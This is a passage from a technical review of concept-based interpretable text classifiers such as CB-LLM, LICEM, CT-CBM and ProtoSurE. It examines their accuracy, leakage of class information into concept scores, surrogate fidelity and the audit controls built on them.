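| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concept labels from a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The corrected version predicts the class about as accurately as RoBERTa, and the differences are too small to rank the two, though accuracy doesn't measure whether the concepts are right. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, an earlier paper on CB-LLM, the corrected model with a sparse final layer was slightly ahead of RoBERTa on SST2 (94.8% against 94.2%), but in the later paper it is slightly behind. In the earlier paper, making the final layer sparse lowered the uncorrected model's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.9 points.

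The third row shows a baseline, built on two earlier methods, in which a language model (here Llama 3) is used to label which concepts apply to a text. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected CB-LLM significantly outperforms this baseline, which is true on all four datasets with GPT-2 but only on AG News with RoBERTa. The baseline had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, which put it at a disadvantage. Its good results despite this suggest that a language model's answers are better training data than similarity scores, at least for predicting the class.

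The reason for the small number of labels is cost:

| Task | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the training set with embeddings | 9 seconds | 1.6 hours | 15 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Labelling 1,000 texts with Llama 3 | 3.4 hours | 8.1 hours | 4.3 hours | 8.8 hours |

At the same speed, labelling all 560,000 Yelp training reviews with Llama 3 would take about 190 days. Training on Yelp takes about nine hours with or without the concept layer. These times provide no evidence about the quality of the labels.

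To evaluate the concepts themselves, Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the texts that produced its highest outputs. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline averaged 2.75.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 |
| Baseline | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 |

The baseline's low ratings on the datasets other than SST2 may reflect a shortage of labelled texts rather than a weakness of language-model labels. SST2, where the baseline ties, has only 6,920 training texts, so 1,000 labelled texts are about 14% of them. The other datasets have between 120,000 and 560,000 training texts, so 1,000 is less than 1%.

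The ratings also cover only the texts with the highest outputs, where a concept is easiest to recognise, so they don't measure how well CB-LLM handles mild complaints or denials. Even these texts include mistakes. For example, one of the five listed for the concept "Clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint about a film that relies on knees in the crotch for laughs. It is on the right topic but takes the opposite view, which is the typical error of similarity scores.

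In a second task, workers compared the two models' explanations for the same text. They preferred CB-LLM's in half of the answers and the baseline's in 29%. Both tasks measure the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

In the last experiment, Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced" in the model and ran the Yelp test reviews again. The label changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. In one, the reviewer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and with the concept off, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" determined the label. A separate model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly containing the "overpriced" concept. Switching off "Unappetizing food" changed 370 labels, and by the same measure 313 of those reviews contained that concept.

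The 2,726 changed labels are solid evidence of how much CB-LLM's decisions depend on that one output, because the experiment changed nothing else. The 79% measures how often the output's name fits the reviews it decided. For the other 564 reviews, either the output responded to something other than high prices or the separate model missed the complaint. Sun and colleagues don't report the same percentage for negative reviews whose labels stayed the same, which would show how far 79% is above the usual level.

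They present the removal as making predictions fairer, since people disagree about what counts as expensive, but it probably made many labels wrong. The corrected CB-LLM misclassifies about 740 of the 38,000 Yelp test reviews. If that was the version they edited, at most 740 of the changes could have fixed an error, so at least 1,980 replaced a correct label with a wrong one on reviews that had given the business a bad rating.

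Switching off one output also doesn't ensure that the model ignores price. Other concepts on the list may respond to the same complaints.

### A separate rule or equation for each text

CB-LLM uses the same weights for every review, which can cause errors when the context changes a concept's importance. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug review that mentions a side effect but adds that most other medications cause it too. A model with a fixed negative weight for "side effects" may label the review negative, although the patient is satisfied. The paper's model, LICEM, computes new weights for each text, so it can give "side effects" a weight near zero in this review.

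LICEM began as one of two variants in an earlier paper, *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024). One variant produces logical rules, and the other, which became the published LICEM, produces linear equations. Both first compute a small vector and a score between 0 and 1 for every concept in the text. The vector can hold details that a single score can't, such as the remark about other medications.

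In the rule variant, two small neural networks read each concept's vector. One decides whether the concept is relevant to the class, and the other decides whether the rule requires it to be present or absent. The class applies if every relevant concept is as required:

class = AND over all concepts of [relevant ⇒ (required value ⇔ concept score)]

Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the model computes "and" by taking the smallest value among the conditions. For example, the rule for "positive" might be "good food and not overpriced", with scores of 0.9 for "good food" and 0.3 for "overpriced". If "not" means one minus the score, the result is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.7. Raising "good food" to 1.0 would leave the result at 0.7, so excellent food can't make up for a high price as it could in a weighted sum.

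LICEM replaces the rule with an equation:

score of a class = Σ (weight × concept score) + constant

Neural networks compute both the weights and the constant from the concept vectors. For example, a weight of −1.8 for "side effects" multiplied by a concept score of 0.8 adds −1.44 to the class score. Training penalises large weights to keep the equations short. It also penalises large constants, since a large enough constant could decide the class without any concepts.

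The earlier paper compares these variants with a fixed linear layer and a decision tree on data with human concept labels. The figures are percentage accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Combining step | CEBaB (restaurants) | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, fixed weights | 71.4 ± 9.7 | 42.7 ± 7.0 | 34.6 ± 10.1 |
| Decision tree | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 65.0 ± 0.0 | 47.2 ± 0.4 |
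| Rule for each text | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 76.3 ± 0.5 | 65.4 ± 0.8 |
| Equation for each text | 89.3 ± 0.4 | 73.3 ± 3.4 | 63.3 ± 0.1 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 88.8 ± 0.8 | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 63.7 ± 1.2 |

On this evidence, rules and equations for individual texts are about as accurate as an ordinary network, and neither is better on all three datasets. Both also work without human concept labels, reaching about 89% on CEBaB when a language model supplied the concept answers.

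The fixed linear layer performed very poorly, but its results varied widely between runs, which suggests that it trained badly. CB-LLM also uses a fixed linear layer and came within about five points of RoBERTa even without the correction, though it used hundreds of concepts, compared with four in CEBaB.

A more powerful combining step explains only part of the extra accuracy. A large set of decision trees, which can represent very complicated combinations of the concept scores, reached 83.0% on CEBaB. The remaining six points probably come from information in the concept vectors that the scores don't contain. The networks use that information to choose the weights, and the reader sees only the result. A concept score of 0.8 contributes +0.8 with a weight of +1 and −0.8 with a weight of −1, so the same concept can support either label.

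The equation is therefore exact for one text but of little help in understanding how the classifier treats others. It may be useful to an owner who disputes one label. A regulator who wants to know how the classifier generally treats price would have to check how much the weight for "overpriced" varies across many reviews.

The rules can also be misleading. One review in the earlier paper praises the food but complains that it came so quickly that the diners felt rushed. The equation variant explains the review's positive label with good food alone, while the rule variant explains it with "good food and not good service". Taken literally, this rule requires poor service, so the review would lose its positive label if it praised the service. The rule makes more sense as a list of the concepts the model detected.

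When the same review also includes a complaint about noise, the rule variant adds "not good noise" and changes its label to negative. The equation variant still relies on good food and correctly stays positive. De Santis and colleagues gave this review to a language model with a rule to follow. The model wrote equally sensible explanations of why the review was negative under the three-part rule and why it was positive under a rule that considered only the food. An auditor should therefore keep a record of the rule as well as the explanation based on it.

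Rules can also recommend changes. *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract readable features from research articles, then searches for action rules. These rules suggest changes that should lead to a better outcome. For a restaurant, such a rule might be "if the food is good and the service is slow, speed up the service". The quality of the advice depends on how reliable the link is between the feature and the outcome.

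### Trees that split on similarity

The decision trees in the examples above split on the answers to concept tests, but a tree can also work directly on word vectors, comparing one coordinate with a threshold at each split. Gan and colleagues built such trees to predict the next word of a children's story, not to classify concepts, but their trees show how using word vectors can affect what a split means.

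Their trees use word vectors with 100 coordinates, none of which has a name. To make the splits readable, they replaced these coordinates with 20 new ones:

1. They grouped more than 16,000 word vectors into 20 clusters.
2. They chose the word closest to the centre of each cluster, such as "Lily", a common name in the stories.
3. They expressed every other word as a combination of these 20 words, as closely as possible.

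The word "Lily" has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, so a split on that coordinate roughly tests whether a word similar to "Lily" appears in the text.

This is only approximately true, because the tree receives one weighted average of all the word vectors, in which recent words count more, rather than each word separately. Most word vectors are mixtures of the 20 chosen ones, so many words can raise or lower the "Lily" coordinate.

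In a made-up restaurant example of this effect, one coordinate stands for "price", a split has a threshold of 0.15, and all words count equally. The values are the words' "price" coordinates.

| Five-word text | Values | Average | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word about price | 1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | yes |
| Five words loosely related to price | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | yes |
| One word about price, one that points the other way | 1.0, −0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | no |

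The second text passes even though it has no word clearly about price, while the third has such a word and fails. If recent words get more weight, the same word may also pass the split at the end of a text and fail at the beginning. Averaging token vectors can blur a sentence embedding in a similar way.

The model's size also makes its predictions hard to interpret. Gan and colleagues display 31 nodes of one tree, but the full model combines many trees with about 300,000 nodes in total, so a reader who follows a single path learns little about the final prediction.

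Better inputs can also make a tree harder to interpret. On four yes-or-no reasoning tasks, trees that used averaged word vectors had a mean accuracy of 63.2%. Trees that used the output of the transformer GPT-2 reached 77.4%, but they split on coordinates that have no names.

In a decision tree built on concept scores, each split is named after a concept, but the same name can mean different things at different splits. If the software chooses the thresholds, it picks those that best separate the classes. One branch may then split "overpriced" at 0.47 and another at 0.22, even though most reviews that pass the lower threshold don't complain about price. To prevent this, the auditor can first fix each concept's threshold using human labels, then let the software choose only which concept to test next.

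## How class information leaks into concept scores

Leakage is class information in concept scores that goes beyond the meaning of the concepts' names. A classifier that uses this information may predict the correct labels even when the explanation based on its concept scores is wrong.

Neither of the following two reviews mentions money. Review A reads "We waited half an hour, but the risotto was worth it." Review B reads "The risotto was good, but we waited half an hour and nobody apologised." Under the made-up scores used here, both reviews pass the tests for good food and slow service and fail the test for "overpriced".

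| Concept | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | Weight on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 | +2 |
| slow service | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1 |
| overpriced | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −30 |

A classifier that uses only the yes-or-no answers must give both reviews the same label. One that multiplies the weights by the scores, with a constant of 6, gets a total of +0.59 for A and −0.61 for B, so it labels A positive and B negative. The whole difference comes from 0.04 on "overpriced". Review B sounds annoyed, and an encoder may place annoyed reviews slightly closer to every kind of complaint. Training fits the weights to the scores without using the concept names, so the classifier will use this difference if it improves the predictions. The owner then sees price given as the reason for B's negative label.

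### Concepts that never occur

Early work on leakage used images. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) set up an extreme case with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. Parity predictions based on these concepts should be right half the time, but a network given the concept probabilities was right 69% of the time.

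The predicted probability that an image shows a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it also contains information about what the image looks like. A handwritten 9 usually resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, which means even a tiny probability of "4" can help identify the digit.

Earlier work had attributed leakage to training the concepts and the label together. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept network first, without the parity labels, and the leakage still occurred. Concept scores based on sentence embeddings can likewise leak class information even when the encoder was not trained on the class labels.

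The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices, such as the range of the concept outputs. In an artificial dataset from the same paper, the true concept labels predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy, while the continuous concept outputs predicted it with 95.9%. Squeezing those outputs into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the accuracy to 89.5%. High class accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts themselves matter.

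### What thresholds block

A threshold would remove the 0.04 that separated the two reviews. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023) argues for discrete concepts because they limit how much information can pass through. For example, three yes-or-no tests allow only eight combinations of answers.

But 248 tests allow 2²⁴⁸ combinations of results, and their errors can add up. Suppose an auditor tests for parking, parasols, tap water and other concepts irrelevant to the label. The encoder scores cheerful reviews slightly higher on all of them, so each test detects its concept in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. One such test predicts the class with 55% accuracy. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is about 84% accurate with 101 tests and about 98% accurate with 401. Real tests share many errors, so accuracy would rise more slowly.

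Mahinpei and colleagues measured this effect with meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and treated the side of each plane on which an image fell as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with continuous scores |
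|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Accuracy stops improving at about 78% with yes-or-no answers, while with continuous scores it approaches the 99% that a similar network reaches from the pixels. Thresholds therefore block much of the leakage, but 78% from meaningless concepts is still far above chance. These figures may not carry over to text, because the four digits are unusually simple data.

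An auditor can also fit the combining rule on human answers to the concept questions instead of on the scores. The weight of −30 on "overpriced" would then be unlikely, because human readers would answer "no" for both reviews. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) call this independent training in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, and say it tends to minimise leakage but lowers the accuracy of the class predictions.

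### The argument over CB-LLM's correction

CB-LLM's correction step deliberately adds class information by setting a concept's training target to zero when the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that says "Best ramen in town, though eighteen dollars is too much for a bowl" gets a target of zero for "overpriced", the same as a review that never mentions price. This trains the model to give the review a low score for "overpriced" even though the reviewer complains about the price.

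The effect is easiest to see if the concept layer minimises squared error. If s is the similarity score for "overpriced", the target is s for negative reviews and 0 for positive ones, and the best prediction is

output = (probability that the review is negative) × s

With s = 0.41, the output is 0.40 if the review is 98% likely to be negative and 0.008 if it is 98% likely to be positive. The "overpriced" output therefore multiplies a class prediction by a measure of topic. CB-LLM uses a different loss, so the formula isn't exact for it, but its targets depend on the class in the same way. The final layer can then recover the class from the concept outputs. A concept bottleneck is supposed to predict the concepts first and use them to predict the class, but here the concept outputs already depend on a class prediction. Thresholds would hardly help, because a single clear "yes" from a concept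 of the negative class is enough to identify the class.

Sun and colleagues defend the correction as a way to repair embedding scores, which can differ from human judgement. It removes scores that don't fit the class, which is sometimes right. A positive review that says "not overpriced at all" has a high similarity score for "overpriced", but the correct target is zero. The correction also makes more sense for news topics, since a concept typical of sports reports rarely applies to a business story. But restaurant reviews often mix praise and complaints, and the correction removes the score for a real complaint in a positive review just as it does for a denial.

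Sun and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle the matter. The correction raises accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, and this is a fair result because the model doesn't see the class of a test review. But better concepts and more leakage would both raise accuracy. The human ratings compare the corrected model with a different method, not with uncorrected CB-LLM. When they switched off "overpriced", they examined reviews that changed from negative to positive, but the objection concerns reviews that were positive from the start.

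A direct test would use positive reviews in which human readers found a complaint about price, and count how many of those complaints the model detects with and without the correction. Until someone runs this test, an auditor is better off with the uncorrected version, even though it is up to five points less accurate.

### Missing concepts and residual connections

Leakage gets worse when the set of concepts is incomplete. Completeness is the degree to which the concepts are enough to predict the output. When they aren't enough, a model can improve its accuracy by passing the missing information through the scores of the concepts it has.

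Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage with three independent hidden numbers. The label was "yes" if at least two were positive, and each concept was whether one of the numbers was positive. They then left out the third concept. The other two determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the third, so no classifier given only their true values can exceed 75% accuracy. The bottleneck model, trained on concepts and labels together, exceeded 90% because its two outputs also contained information about the third concept. Given one case where the third concept was true and one where it was false, either output could rank them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

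Adding concepts reduces the pressure to leak class information, but each new concept also adds a score that can leak it. In this experiment, a spare, unnamed output didn't solve the problem because it didn't consistently represent the missing concept.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a different remedy in 2022. As Moreau and colleagues summarise it, a residual connection alongside the concepts carries the information they fail to capture. The concept scores are then less likely to encode that information, but part of every prediction bypasses the named concepts.

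An auditor can measure that part. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) computes, for each class,

residual share = |residual contribution| / (|residual contribution| + Σ |concept contribution|)

If the residual adds 1.2 to a class score and three concepts add 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the residual's share is 1.2/3.0, or 40%. Any explanation that lists only the three concepts should also state the residual's share.

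A residual connection can also carry information that the concept outputs should carry. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in a text-generating version of CB-LLM, which has an unnamed layer beside the concept outputs. When they turned up one concept, such as "sport", the model wrote matching text in 52% of cases for news categories and 21% for encyclopedia categories. They then trained the unnamed layer to make concept information harder for a second classifier to detect, and the success rates rose to 85% and 76%. The unnamed layer had probably been duplicating the concepts, so changing a concept often had little effect.

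### CT-CBM and its temporary residual

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) present CT-CBM, which starts from a transformer that already classifies texts and leaves its weights unchanged. CT-CBM uses a residual connection only during training.

1. A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, lists the main topics of each training text. Software clusters similar topics, and Gemma names each cluster after seeing the 15 topics nearest its centre. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities".
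2. Each cluster becomes a concept with a difference vector in the transformer's own embedding space. The method multiplies the concept's importance to the transformer's class scores by the F1 with which a simple test detects it, and ranks the concepts by the result.
3. The first concept set is a small one that covers at least 99% of the training texts, so nearly every text contains at least one concept. To avoid duplicates, the method groups concepts that occur in the same texts and picks from different groups.
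4. Training fits a concept layer and a sparse linear layer, with a residual connection beside them.
5. If the model without the residual reaches at least 95% of the performance of the model with it, training stops and the residual goes. Otherwise the method adds more concepts and repeats the training.

The final model has no unnamed channel, but a concept set may pass the stopping rule as complete because its scores leak, since leakage also improves the model without the residual. The 95% limit is also generous. If the model with the residual has an accuracy of 91%, the model without it needs only 86.5%. The version of the paper with the residual-share formula instead stopped when the moving average of that share no longer fell.

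Rare concepts are also at a disadvantage because the test in step 2 sets its threshold at the median, so about half of all texts pass. For a concept found in 5% of texts, precision therefore can't exceed 10% and F1 can't exceed about 0.18. A forbidden property that few texts mention will rank low even if the transformer relies on it heavily.

Bhan and colleagues compared CT-CBM with CB-LLM and C3M, an earlier method that trains on yes-or-no concept labels. The table gives their results for BERT. "Accuracy" measures class prediction and "F1" measures concept detection, both in percent.

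| Dataset | BERT accuracy | C3M accuracy / F1 | CB-LLM accuracy / F1 | CT-CBM accuracy / F1 | Concepts in CT-CBM (in the others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 / 68.8 | 90.0 / 56.0 | 90.6 / 74.5 | 12 (41) |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 / 79.5 | 99.3 / 56.0 | 99.5 / 92.9 | 18 (63) |
| Ledgar (contracts) | 95.6 | 97.0 / 64.7 | 95.1 / 47.7 | 96.1 / 80.2 | 13 (78) |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 / 53.5 | 57.9 / 29.2 | 56.7 / 62.3 | 15 (57) |
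| Movie Genre | 91.7 | 91.6 / 68.7 | 91.4 / 29.8 | 92.7 / 84.5 | 14 (68) |

CB-LLM's accuracy is within about a point of BERT's on four of the five datasets, although its concept outputs match the concept labels poorly. On DBpedia, it classifies 99.3% of texts correctly with a concept F1 of only 56.0. Leakage would produce this pattern, which is the strongest evidence from text that a model can predict classes accurately without predicting concepts accurately.

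This comparison doesn't prove leakage in CB-LLM, though. It comes from a competitor, and its concept labels come from Gemma, not from people. C3M and CT-CBM trained on Gemma's labels, while CB-LLM learns to reproduce embedding scores, so the test favours the other two. Bhan and colleagues also "discretized" CB-LLM's continuous outputs to compute F1 but don't state the cut-off, and a poor cut-off can give a good score a low F1. They also don't say whether they applied the correction step, so its effect on these figures is unknown.

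CB-LLM's F1 on Medical Abstracts also differs between versions of the paper. The earlier version gives 25.2 with BERT and no result for the larger DeBERTa, because training had failed. The later version gives 29.2 with BERT and 25.2 with DeBERTa.

CT-CBM's F1 benefits from being averaged over only a dozen or so concepts, which the method picked partly for being easy to detect, while the other methods had to detect all 41 to 78. Ignoring detectability when choosing concepts reduced the F1 from 84.5 to 76.4 on Movie Genre, but changed it by at most two points on AG News and DBpedia. The labels matter even more. When Bhan and colleagues used CT-CBM's cheaper labels, based on one list of topics per text, its F1 on AG News fell from 74.5 to 52.1, slightly below C3M's 54.8.

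Bhan and colleagues say the residual reduces leakage, but their experiments don't measure leakage directly. The best indirect evidence is that correcting up to four concepts by hand at test time raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on Movie Genre. Moreau and colleagues note that such corrections can make predictions worse in a model that relies on leaked information, so these small gains are mildly reassuring.

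An example in the earlier version suggests the opposite. On news articles, the concept "Financial terms related to money" is important for predicting "Science and Technology", but one of the words that activate it is "internet". An auditor who saw only the concept's name would conclude that the model associates money with science.

### Controls an auditor can run

The easiest control is to compare yes-or-no concept scores with continuous ones. The auditor fits the combining rule once on each kind of score and compares the accuracy on new texts. A large gap suggests leakage but doesn't measure how much there is, because some of the gap may come from real differences in degree. A furious complaint about price, for example, deserves more weight than a mild one. The yes-or-no scores may also leak, even when there is no gap. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a gap as a reason to look for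 missing concepts or to split a broad concept into narrower ones.

Random concepts give a baseline for both versions. The auditor replaces every concept vector with a random direction in the embedding space, sets each threshold so that the same share of texts passes as before, and fits new weights. If the real concepts reach 88% accuracy and the random ones reach 81%, most of the 88% can be reached without the named concepts, and the auditor shouldn't present it as evidence for the named reasons. There have to be as many random concepts as real ones, because random concepts become more predictive as their number grows.

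Bhan and colleagues ran a weaker control on text. They kept the real concepts but replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ranked by importance | Accuracy, random importance | Concept F1, ranked by importance | Concept F1, random importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| DBpedia | 99.5 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
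| Movie Genre | 92.7 | 91.7 | 84.5 | 71.9 |

The choice of concepts hardly affects the class predictions. Many small sets of real topics may contain enough information to classify a news story, or the scores may leak so much class information that almost any set would work. This control can't distinguish between these explanations, because all its candidates were real topics and the ranking still took detectability into account. A control that used random directions would help to distinguish them.

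Shuffling the concept names tests whether the names are informative. Accuracy can't show this, because it stays the same when "overpriced" and "slow service" swap names. The auditor gives people explanations, some with the true names and some with shuffled ones, and asks them to match each explanation to its text. If they do equally well with shuffled names, the true names aren't helping them. For a model like CB-LLM, the auditor should shuffle names only among concepts of the same class. Otherwise people can succeed by noticing that "overpriced" is a complaint and choosing an angry review.

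A cap on the number of concepts limits how much class information can leak and keeps the explanation readable. Sun and colleagues mention a measure for this purpose from image classification, the Number of Effective Concepts. CT-CBM's results suggest that a cap need not reduce accuracy much, since its 12 concepts on AG News gave about the same accuracy as the 41 used by the other methods. But a tight cap can make the concept set incomplete, which makes leakage through continuous scores more likely. An auditor should plot accuracy against the number of concepts, for both yes-or-no answers and continuous scores, instead of testing a single cap.

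Moreau and colleagues measure leakage for each concept separately. They use mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a predicted concept ĉ, a reference concept label c and a class y,

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, or one bit for two equally common classes. If human answers about "overpriced" provide 0.2 bits about the class and the model's score provides 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.3. On news articles with photographs, Moreau and colleagues found that poorly detected concepts leaked more class information, and that concepts which leaked class information also tended to leak information about one another. They then added a penalty on leakage to the training loss, which reduced it.

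The result depends on the reference labels. Moreau and colleagues used cosine similarities from pretrained encoders as c, so any class information that leaks into those similarities cancels out in the subtraction. For the two risotto reviews, a model that reproduced the scores of 0.20 and 0.24 perfectly would have a measured leakage of zero. An auditor needs human answers as the reference to find that kind of leakage.

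## How a concept classifier is attached to the transformer under audit

Even when run correctly, concept tests on a review describe only the review unless they are connected to the transformer that labelled it. An auditor can connect them in three ways. An external surrogate embeds the reviews with a separate encoder and learns to reproduce the transformer's labels. A readout computes concept scores from the transformer's own activations, the vectors it produces while processing a review. A replacement puts a layer of concept scores between the review and the label, which creates a new model.

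| Arrangement | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
| External surrogate | reviews and the transformer's labels for them | "A rule based on these concepts gives the same label on most reviews." |
| Readout | access to the activations | "The activations at this layer contain information about price." |
| Replacement | the weights, and permission to change the model | "The new model's label depends on these scores, and the old model usually gives the same label." |

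None of these sentences says that the transformer labelled a review negative because of the price.

### What fidelity guarantees

High fidelity, meaning that the surrogate gives the same label as the transformer on most inputs, is easy to get. If two binary classifiers are each 95% accurate on 1,000 reviews, each mislabels 50, so together they mislabel at most 100 different reviews. Both are right on the remaining 900 or more, so they agree there. In general, classifiers with accuracies p and q agree on at least a fraction p + q − 1 of the inputs.

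The proof doesn't depend on how either classifier reaches its labels. If the concept classifier and the transformer were both 95% accurate, fidelity would be at least 90% even if the concept classifier had been trained only on human labels, not on the transformer's outputs. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) make the same point in terms of disagreement when they note that two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on 20% of inputs.

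The auditor should therefore also report fidelity on the reviews the transformer got wrong, which are often the disputed ones. Agreement on the other reviews may only mean that both models classified them correctly, which can't explain agreement on the errors. A surrogate that labelled every review correctly would have 95% fidelity to a transformer with 95% accuracy, but zero fidelity on the transformer's errors.

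With two classes, the auditor can calculate this figure from three others. Let e be the transformer's error rate, d the share of inputs on which the models disagree, and g the transformer's accuracy minus the surrogate's. In every disagreement exactly one model is right, so the surrogate corrects the transformer on (d − g)/2 of the inputs, and

fidelity on errors = 1 − (d − g)/(2e)

If both models are 95% accurate on a two-class task and agree on 97% of inputs, the concept classifier repeats 1 − 0.03/0.10, or 70%, of the transformer's errors. On 1,000 reviews, that is 35 of 50 errors, with a 95% Wilson interval from 56% to 81%, so the auditor needs a large test set to estimate this share precisely.

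The share of the transformer's errors that the surrogate matches also needs a baseline, because a confusing review can mislead any classifier and some apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels. For this baseline, the auditor can train a second copy of the concept classifier on human labels. If the copy matches 60% of the transformer's errors and the surrogate matches 70%, only ten percentage points come from imitating the transformer.

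### Sentence prototypes in ProtoSurE

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built an external surrogate called ProtoSurE for language models that classify texts. It works in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and run each one through a separate encoder.
2. Average the token vectors of each sentence, with more weight on tokens that seem to have influenced the language model.
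3. Compare each sentence vector with a set of learned vectors, called prototypes, by cosine similarity.
4. Multiply the similarities by class weights and add up the results over all sentences.

In one example, a hotel review praises a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the "positive" score. The praise for the staff adds 0.70 and the praise for the breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02. The score for "negative" is 0.45.

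ProtoSurE starts from a vector, called a prototype, instead of starting from a named concept and looking for its vector. The prototype is initially the centre of a cluster of training sentences, and training then moves it to improve ProtoSurE's match with the language model's labels. The method explains the prototype by displaying the training sentence closest to it.

Using prototype sentences spares the auditor from writing a list of concepts, but it can be unclear which concept a prototype represents. "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" could represent cleanliness, comfort, bedrooms or enthusiasm, and the calculation is the same whichever one it represents. The auditor also can't request a prototype for a forbidden property such as cuisine. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and generally got better results with more, but every sentence has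 some similarity to all of them, so an explanation that lists one prototype per sentence leaves out most of the sum.

ProtoSurE's fidelity averaged 89.6% across four open language models and four datasets. In the main results for three of those models, it ranged from 70.2% on encyclopedia entries to 98.6% on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE needs few examples and no human labels. For one model, 128 hotel reviews gave a fidelity of 96.5%, and 1,024 gave 98.4%. The main results don't include a separate figure for the language models' errors. Fidelity on hotel reviews may be high largely because good and bad reviews are easy to tell apart.

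One of their experiments suggests that fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate captures the language model's reasons. The token weights in step 2 are the surrogate's only information about which words influenced the language model. Removing them lowered average fidelity to Llama 3.1 8B only from 91.9% to 91.1%.

Wei and colleagues also tested the explanations on the language models by deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and running the model again. The label changed in 16.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the best of four older methods. This is evidence that ProtoSurE finds sentences that matter to the model, but the test doesn't show whether the sentence about the room mattered because it mentions cleanliness or because it sounds enthusiastic.

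### Concept scores from the model's own activations

A surrogate's encoder may represent a review differently than the transformer does. A readout avoids this problem because its concept vectors lie in the transformer's own activation space. The formula for the concept test is the same for both.

In August 2026, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested such a readout on sentences from company reports and news articles. Their concepts were the three parts of ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria by which investors judge companies. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each. The researchers used four language models without changing their weights:

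1. They placed each sentence in a fixed prompt about the concept and recorded the last token's activation at every layer.
2. At each layer, they trained a predictor of the expert labels on 1,000 sentences. The directions in which its output changed most became the concept vectors.
3. They scored new sentences by the cosine similarity between activation and concept vector, averaged over the layers.
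4. They fitted a threshold on 500 other sentences and applied it to the last 500.

They compared this with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations, and with the language model's own yes-or-no answer. They also trained a classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges across the four language models. The concept-vector row uses only the strongest vector at each layer.

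| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 86.4–93.0 | 80.4–83.6 | 75.6–84.2 |
| Cosine similarity with the concept vector | 89.2–93.6 | 81.8–86.8 | 77.0–84.6 |
| Linear probe | 94.3–95.1 | 91.5–92.2 | 85.9–86.3 |
| Classifier on separate embeddings | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |

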